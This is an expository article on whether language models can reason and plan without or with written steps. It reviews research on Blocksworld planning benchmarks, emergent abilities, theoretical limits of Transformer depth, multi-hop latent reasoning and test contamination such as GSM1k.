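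Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one. In their version of the swapping task, dancers trade partners, and the text refers to earlier swaps by name instead of repeating them. The best reasoning model scored 44.8% on the new test and the best ordinary model 9.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores can lower sharply.

The researchers made each task harder until two existing Google models both scored below 70% on it, so low scores at release were part of the design and don't show that models had reached a new limit.

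### Blocks on a table

Claims about planning lasted longer than those about logic puzzles. In June 2022 a group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning, argued that tests such as GSM8K were too shallow to support the claims people were making about language models' reasoning. The group's paper, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), proposed a harder set of tests, which became known as PlanBench.

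Most of the work on planning uses Blocksworld, a standard exercise in the field. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another, and the goal is to rearrange them using a hand that can hold one block at a time and can't move a block with another on top. A plan is a list of moves, and a program checks whether every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. Automatic checking removes the subjective grading that had made Marcus and Davis's stories hard to compare.

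In one problem, the red block was on the blue one, the yellow block was on the orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-3 solved it by unstacking yellow, putting it down, picking up orange and stacking it on red. But the solved example in the prompt had used the same four moves with other colours, so GPT-3 only needed to copy the pattern.

GPT-3 did badly when copying wasn't enough. In one problem, seven blocks start on the table and must be stacked into a single tower. GPT-3 took the goals in the order the question listed them. It put the red block on the blue one and then tried to pick up the blue one, which is illegal with the red block on top. A person would see that the tower has to be built from the bottom up.

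GPT-3 found a valid plan for 3 of 500 ordinary problems, or 0.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues called this dismal but wrote that they did not claim "no LLM [large language model] systems could potentially ever" reason well about actions. Their paper reports that a model of the time failed, although many people would read its title as a stronger claim.

In February 2023 the group extended the tests in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). They gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. The best model in that round, text-davinci-002, solved 6.8% of its problems. It solved none of those with five blocks, and its accuracy on problems it had solved dropped sharply when the researchers changed the example in the prompt.

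A second paper with the same main title followed in May and added GPT-4, which solved 34.3% of the problems. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues also tried methods that had worked on school mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems, and it reached about 20%. They also showed GPT-4 a chain-of-thought example suited to planning, which described the state of the table before and after every move. This raised its score only to 35.6%, whereas written steps had tripled the scores of large models on GSM8K.

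### The same problems with other names

Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 solved even a third of the problems partly because its training text contained so much about stacking blocks. They replaced the names in the problems with misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The prompt still stated all the rules, and the problems kept exactly the same structure. The change makes no difference to a planning program, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

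GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3%. The table gives results, in percent, on 600 problems of each kind. The prompts for the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models included one solved example, and those for the last two models included none.

| Model | Tested | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2023 | 1.0 | 0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 2023 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4, with written states | 2023 | 35.6 | 9.0 |
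| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 2024 | 62.6 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 97.8 | 52.8 |

Ordinary language models made large gains on the original problems in two years and almost none on the renamed ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed problems even when given a translation of the strange words back into block-stacking terms. If it could have translated each problem and then planned as well as usual, it would have solved about a third, so the misleading words, which might confuse people too, probably don't fully explain its failures.

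The last row comes from September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved nearly all of the ordinary blocks problems. They also replaced the names with random strings, in case the version with misleading names had leaked into training data. o1 still solved 37.3% of these problems, where earlier models had solved almost none.

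On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, the model recognised only 27 of them and wrote a full plan that could not work for 54. Running it on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with less than $2 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved each of the 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

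The "LRM" in their title stands for large reasoning model, and they treated o1 as a different kind of system from ordinary language models. They thought ordinary language models retrieve something close to text they have seen, and were unlikely ever to do the reasoning that planning needs. This position is stronger than the one in the 2022 paper. Separating o1 from language models let them keep that position while accepting o1's results. LeCun makes a similar distinction when he says that models which search among lines of reasoning are no longer "pure".

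The distinction is reasonable because o1 had extra training aimed at reasoning and wasn't simply bigger. If the claim was that scale alone was not enough, o1 doesn't refute it. But o1 still produces its plans one token at a time, and a forecaster who had heard that language models can't plan would have been surprised by its score of 97.8%.

### Against the planning programs

PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four of its collections, including the renamed blocks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% unaided. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but when it worked through a formal description of each problem, it solved every problem in three of the collections and over 90% in the fourth.

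Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made a harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight settings from an international planning competition, some with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 moves. They compared language models, without tools, with the competition's winning programs, which had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

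| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best planning program. It solved only 14 fewer problems when the names in them were replaced with random strings, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 lost most of its score when names were changed.

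In its written reasoning, the model often recognised four of the eight settings from their structure, even with every name scrambled, so it could have recalled strategies from its training. If that explained its success, scrambling should have reduced the number of problems it solved more in the four settings it never recognised. The number fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the settings it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

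The lead over the planning program comes mainly from settings where plans repeat a pattern, such as making sandwiches for children, where Gemini solved 44 problems and the program solved 23. In a setting about planetary rovers, the program won by 31 to 16. Any valid plan counted, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues say that planning programs are still far better at finding the shortest one. The programs need only a single processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, while the language models run on large clusters of expensive chips.

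These reservations matter to someone choosing a planning tool, but they don't support the original claim that language models can't plan, which was about whether models could find valid plans at all.

### Long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Two other papers drew wide attention by testing models on problems that can be lengthened one step at a time. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, tested models on long multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a task about choosing numbers from a list. In a grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and what they drink. The researchers drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results, which let them measure how many steps it needed and find where a model went wrong.

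GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. It solved about 10% of puzzles with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, after which it did well on numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on longer ones. The team concluded that models match parts of a problem to pieces they have seen in training, and don't learn a general method.

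This fitted the 2023 evidence, including the renamed blocks, but the failures at multiplication depended on the training method. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Shieber and Yejin Choi (who had also worked on *Faith and Fate*) trained the smallest GPT-2 model to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. It had trained on numbers of that length, so the result doesn't show whether it could multiply longer ones.

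In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

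On small puzzles, models that answered without long reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later explained that it had started as a joke and contained errors, but its three main objections can be checked separately.

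First, long solutions exceed the output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Claude. If a move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens and 13 disks need over 80,000. The limit therefore explains why models failed on the largest towers, but not a collapse at around eight to ten disks.

The second objection is decisive for River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable versions, and reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. They also found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks,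 even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

The third objection concerns tools. Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly. A programmer would handle 32,767 nearly identical moves the same way. However, the program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning, and the Apple team had wanted to know whether a model could carry out a long procedure by itself.

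Later models have done better at that too. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5, working without tools, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disk tower needs. The plan was for moving passengers by lift, and such repetitive tasks make long plans easier. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) warns that length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a short plan can be hard when reaching one goal undoes another. In the Apple results, for example, Claude could solve the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

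### Checking and trying again

Puzzle tests are stricter than most work. A single illegal move invalidates a 1,000-move plan, and a model without tools can't try a move and see what happens. A programmer who makes a mistake, by contrast, usually gets an error message and another chance.

In 2023 tests, Valmeekam and colleagues found that language models produced more correct plans when they had a program point out the errors in a model's plan and then asked the model for a new one. They reported that by September 2024 this method had solved 82% of the problems in part of the ordinary block set and 70% of a set of delivery problems. GPT-4 on its own had solved 34.3% of the full set of block problems and 14% of the delivery problems.

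The method requires a program that can recognise a mistake. Nobody has one for a wedding plan or a menu, and the 2023 paper warns that people judging such plans often accept one that sounds plausible but would not work.

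## Why accuracy looked flat as models grew

A long plan fails if one move in it is illegal, and a word problem usually fails if one line of the working is wrong. Tests that mark only the end result therefore hide progress on the steps. If a problem takes k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

P(correct answer) = pᵏ

The table applies this to four invented models. All scores are percentages.

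| Parameters | One step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 50 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 70 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 10¹¹ | 90 | 59 | 35 |
| 10¹² | 98 | 90 | 82 |

Success on single steps rises steadily, but the ten-step score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A line through the ten-step scores of only the two smaller models rises by 2.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 80% at about 10³⁸ parameters, whereas 10¹² is enough in the example. The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters for the MATH competition problems also came from a line through very low scores.

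But compounding doesn't explain every failed forecast. The estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters for GSM8K came from scores of about 21% and 34%, which are well above zero. If a typical problem takes four steps, those scores correspond to per-step success of about 67% and 76%, and a score of 80% needs about 95%. Extending the per-step figures in a straight line gives 10¹⁴ parameters, while assuming that each increase in size cuts the per-step error rate by the same proportion gives 10¹⁸. Correcting for compounding would not have made the forecast close to accurate, because most of the error came from changes in training and method.

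### Sudden jumps or smooth progress

Jason Wei, who led the work on chain-of-thought prompting, also helped popularise the idea that abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, and if extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Their examples include GPT-3's sudden improvement at adding numbers. They also count some methods as emergent, including chain-of-thought prompting, because it helped only large models.

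Scale did overturn one claimed ceiling, on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, given one solved example, did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design or its training task might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance without that change, although the 62-billion-parameter version had not. PaLM had also trained on more text than GPT-3, so the result supports scaling in the broad sense, which includes training data as well as model size.

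In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as it grows. The probability that it writes a given token correctly is e^(−loss), so for an answer of L tokens

accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

This is the same calculation as for steps, but applied to tokens. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about L × (1 − e^(−loss)), which falls gradually.

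Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether accuracy looked flat because of how it was measured, using versions of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the right string of digits, rather than whether all of it was right, the models improved smoothly with size. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred, so they also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models were above chance.

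Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-bench, where more than 92% of the jumps that other researchers had identified appeared under just two measures. One requires the answer to match the expected text exactly, and the other is the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score that researchers also used for Gopher. That share is less striking if most BIG-bench tests use one of these measures anyway. For a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's results on tasks with multiple-choice jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

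The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that scoring by exact match, or giving no credit for partial solutions to multi-step problems, might make gradual gains look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss improved among small models even while their scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring methods were at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. A small change in probability can cross a threshold and turn one answer from wrong to right, but the average score jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

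GPT-3's published results also contain a jump that remains after accounting for compounding errors. If each two-digit sum is treated as two independent columns, success per column was about 30%, 34% and 74% for the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Most of that gain came as model size roughly doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen this jump in their own tests, because OpenAI's service offered no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

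Later studies have found other jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' scores during training on MMLU and C-Eval, another collection of exam questions. Scores began to rise only after the general text-prediction loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when the researchers used the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

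*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds random variation between training runs as another possible cause. It reports experiments in which small models were trained on addition many times from different random starting points. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure based on each model's worst token. If larger models are only more likely to land in the better cluster, an experiment with one training run per size can show a sudden jump even though the probability of success rises gradually. Developers rarely train a very large model more than once, so they would have trouble telling a sudden gain in ability from a gradual rise in that probability.

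*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concluded that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

The "mirage" argument is secure on the point that matters most for the forecasts of 2020–2022, which is that a score stuck near zero was poor evidence that models were making no progress. The probability they gave to correct solutions would have been a better guide. But a smooth measure doesn't by itself predict when a model will start getting whole answers right. Wei and colleagues pointed out that their loss curves didn't predict where the jumps in accuracy would come.

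### Tracking swaps through a stack of layers

Scoring can't explain why the same PaLM model solved three times as many school problems when it wrote out its working, since both scores counted only final answers. Part of the reason may be the structure of the network. A Transformer, the design behind all these models, passes text through a stack of layers, each of which processes every token in parallel but needs the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can depend on one another before the model has to produce a token. This number grows much more slowly than the size of the model. The largest GPT-3 had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only eight times as many layers (96 compared with 12).

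For example, in a smaller version of the ball-swapping puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, five people each hold a ball, and pairs of them swap.

| After | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green | yellow | white |
| Ann and Ben swap | blue | red | green | yellow | white |
| Ben and Cal swap | blue | green | red | yellow | white |
| Cal and Eve swap | blue | green | white | yellow | red |
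| Ann and Eve swap | red | green | white | yellow | blue |

A model that writes out the table makes only one swap per row and can read the previous positions from its own text, while a model that must name Ann's ball immediately has to combine all four swaps inside its layers.

The model could combine the swaps in parallel, merging the first with the second while merging the third with the fourth, then merging the two results. Four swaps would then take two rounds, and 1,000 would take about ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

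*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this task in general form. Its results imply that a network with a fixed number of layers, storing its numbers with a fixed number of digits, can't solve swap sequences of every length without writing out steps, even if its layers get much wider as the sequences get longer. If the number of digits may also grow slightly with length, this conclusion depends on a widely held conjecture. With T written steps, however, a fixed number of layers is enough to compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can compute.

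Li, Liu and colleagues also trained Transformers on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks. Three of them, including combining rearrangements like the swaps above, seem to require many sequential steps. With written steps, the networks succeeded on these tasks once they had more than a small minimum number of layers, but without them they needed a great many or failed altogether. The fourth task, addition in which totals wrap around as on a clock, is easy to do in parallel, and shallow networks could learn it without written steps.

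### How many steps, and for which problems

Similar limits apply to ordinary-looking mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider expressions with brackets and the four basic operations, such as (3 + 5) × 4. To keep the numbers small, they use arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at a prime number. If the prime is 7, then 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 1, and 1 × 4 = 4.

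One paper proves that for any fixed number of layers, there is some length of expression at which a Transformer can no longer give every answer directly, unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of the length. The proof assumes that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. Roughly speaking, TC⁰ contains what wide circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NC¹ contains what circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most specialists believed the classes differ, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

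A network with five layers of constant width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out one operation at a time. Feng and colleagues explain that each written result is fed back into the first layer, so the effective depth grows with the length of the working. In their experiments, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60% on mathematical and planning-like tasks, while models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and could handle longer problems than those in their training data.

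The number of written steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares it with the input length, n.

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a Transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every finite-state machine |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more than with none |
| About n | About 1,000 | Can follow any finite-state machine |
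| Up to any fixed power of n | For example, 1,000,000 | Can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one by one and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The swap puzzle is an example, because five balls can be arranged in only 120 ways and each swap leads from one arrangement to another. The negative results again depend on standard conjectures. The positive ones assume small changes to the Transformer's usual design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets the model look back at earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps helps, so on this theory a few words of working won't enable a model to solve a long sequential task.

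Models can also gain depth without writing more words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped Transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The theorems limit models with a fixed number of layers, so they don't apply to a model that can repeat its layers.

### What the theorems leave open

These results show what some setting of the parameters could do, but not that training will find that setting. A network that can in principle work through a problem step by step may still learn a bad procedure. The smallest models, for example, wrote fluent nonsense when given chain-of-thought prompts.

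The limits also concern whether a model can solve problems of every length, and the theorems don't establish the length at which a 96-layer model starts to fail. The theory doesn't rule out solving all of GSM8K's short problems directly, so it can't by itself explain why PaLM did so badly when it answered directly. A model that can't solve every long problem might still correctly answer most of the ones people ask.

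This limit does not explain several early failures. Wide circuits of fixed depth can add two numbers of any length because they can compute all the carries in parallel, and TC⁰ circuits can multiply them. GPT-3's trouble with five-digit sums therefore came from what it had learned, not from a proven shortage of layers. This agrees with the later experiment in which the smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

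### Two facts in one question

Questions that need two facts in a row are a simpler test of reasoning without written steps. To say when the writer of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, a model has to recall that John Boyne wrote it and that he was born in 1971. In October 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model gets such a question wrong even though it can supply each fact separately. They tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the gap didn't shrink as the models grew.

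Larger models answered more of the questions even though the gap stayed the same, because they knew more facts and so had more pairs to combine. But they were no better at combining the facts they knew, which made the unchanged gap one of the better arguments that size alone would not bring multi-step reasoning.

In some newer models, the gap does shrink with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, including authors' birth years and the capitals of countries that contain particular parks. It fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in Meta's Llama 3 family, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 family. The gains got smaller with size, with no improvement between Llama 3's 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Khandelwal and Pavlick used short prompts with ten examples, whereas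 Press and colleagues asked full questions, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Reasoning models did better when they could write before answering, but they still made mistakes. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its o4-mini.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a partial explanation for why models struggle with two-step questions: lower layers find the linking fact, such as the name of a book's author, and upper layers use it to look up the answer. Signs of the first lookup get stronger in larger models, but the second improves little. A model may have learned John Boyne's birth year and still fail if the layers that can retrieve the year come before those that identify him as the author.

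Training may matter more than the number of layers. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 774 million parameters. All three answered at least 93% of single-fact questions correctly, but only 1% of two-fact questions. The paper attributes this to training text that had not shown the models how to combine the facts, rather than to a lack of capacity. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Experiments that use only invented facts may therefore underestimate what models can do with ordinary knowledge.

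A model may answer a multi-step question about real facts correctly without working through the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer the United States because her name often appears near it, so they leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 gave many correct answers with no detectable trace of the fact linking the steps.

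### Three facts at once

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a set of questions about real facts, with answers that are hard to guess and questions that are unlikely to have been memorised whole. One asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. The models had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage they got right.

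| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%, so GPT-4 showed no clear ability to chain three facts. With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Progress has also been uneven, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Gemini's scores are slightly less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning, but a little hidden reasoning might have gone undetected.

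The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that added filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-fact questions and from 18% to 34% on three-fact questions. In 2022, writing dots had not improved LaMDA's scores. Unlike written steps, filler doesn't carry intermediate results forward, so it can't lengthen the chain of operations. It does give the model more positions at which to work in parallel.

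In another test, Greenblatt put the necessary facts in the prompt as tables. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three lookups perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. Its layers could therefore perform four lookups in sequence, and its difficulty was in retrieving the facts from memory at the right moment.

These results also settled a claim Leo Gao made in January 2023, when he predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. His test for 2026 was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered 168, the correct sum, in all 128 attempts. A harder version was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, number 82. Gemini 3 Pro got it right about 80% of the time with filler,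 while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

### How much of the limit remains

Results in mathematics are similar. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% when it had to answer at once, 51% when it also got filler or repeats of the problem, and about 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. When it had to answer at once but saw the problem repeated five times, it solved about half of the problems that would take a good contest student three to four minutes. These times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them, but they are close to the three minutes Woodruff and colleagues found for leading models in 2026.

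It is harder to say how much of this progress came from scale. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, and they have also changed the training. Llama 3 allows the cleanest comparison. Its larger models did much better at first, but the benefit of size had vanished by the last step. Extra parameters may have stopped helping, or they may help again with training better suited to combining facts.

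The early critics had found a real weakness. Models that answered at once were bad at problems with several dependent steps, and making them larger helped less than it did with factual knowledge. But the number of steps they could handle was not fixed, and without writing out the steps, current models can solve problems that GPT-4 could not in 2023. If the conjectures hold, any model with a fixed number of layers will still be unable to track some long sequences of swaps without writing. The forecasts were wrong because they treated this as a limit on what the model could solve, even though it could write down where the balls were after each swap.

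## Do the gains hold on new and altered problems?

Most of the scores that overturned the forecasts come from public tests. GSM8K and MATH have been on the internet since 2021, and companies train their models on text from the internet, so later models may have seen the test questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model can also score well by learning patterns in how people write test questions, even if it has never seen the questions. If memory or such patterns explained most of the gains, the critics of 2020–2022 would have been right about reasoning even though they were wrong about the scores. To test this, researchers have given models new problems they can't have seen and altered versions of familiar ones.

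### Answering without the question

Shortcuts were a known problem before chain-of-thought prompting. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, examined two collections of word problems of the kind children learn to solve by grade four. The best program they tested scored 88.7% on one and 82.2% on the other. When they deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story, it still got 77.7% and 64.4% right.

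A simpler program that ignored word order scored 77.9% on the first collection. It could solve many of the problems by relying on individual words. When John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, it correctly multiplied 3 by 8 to find the total number of letters. But when he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, and the question was how many houses he visited, it multiplied again and answered 72 instead of 8.

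Patel and colleagues then created SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems, by making small changes to 100 existing ones. In one problem, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3 pens, and the question asks how many he has left, which is 5. If the question asks how many Mary has instead, the answer is 8. If Mary gives 3 pens to Jack, he has 11. The best program solved only 43.8% of SVAMP, and about 65% when also trained on other SVAMP problems.

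These programs were small networks trained on a few thousand word problems, so their failures are weak evidence about large language models. Wei and colleagues also tested on SVAMP, where the largest PaLM model solved 69.4% of the problems with standard prompting and 79.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. It therefore depended much less on these shortcuts than the small networks did, though SVAMP had been public for about a year by then.

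### Familiar numbers

A second piece of evidence does come from a language model. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each number appears in it. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two solved examples in the prompt.

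GPT-J got 35.9% of the answers right on average, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. For addition, where it averaged 88.2%, the gap was 16.8 points.

Recalling products the model had seen would produce this pattern. But common numbers also tend to be easier to work with. People write 10 and 20 more often than 87, and multiplying by them is easier. Razeghi and colleagues made no claim about cause and warned that other factors might be involved. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for one of their examples, in which GPT-J scored over 20 points higher with 24 than with 23.

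They also objected to how Brown and colleagues had ruled out memorisation in GPT-3, which was by searching its training text for whole sums. Accuracy in GPT-J was related to the frequency of a single number, which a search for whole sums would miss.

The gap didn't appear in every task. GPT-J reached 100% with 16 examples when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, and it did equally well on rare numbers. So the same model could learn one rule completely and another only for some numbers. The results are good evidence that average scores overstated how general early models' arithmetic was. They don't show that larger or better-trained models would remain this uneven, and a small Llama 3 model later got a perfect score on short sums, so it had no such gap there.

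### A fresh copy of GSM8K

The most direct way to test for contamination is to write a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from any language model. After three rounds of checking, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. They called the set GSM1k and didn't publish it.

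A drop in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers used people to check whether the new and old problems were comparable. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones in the same amount of time.

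The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |

The biggest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both sets. The size of a drop also depended on the solved examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points with one set of examples and 2.3 with another.

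Zhang and colleagues thought strong models can probably solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They thought it less likely that leading companies had been more careful to remove test questions from their training data, because Mistral's largest commercial model showed no drop and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

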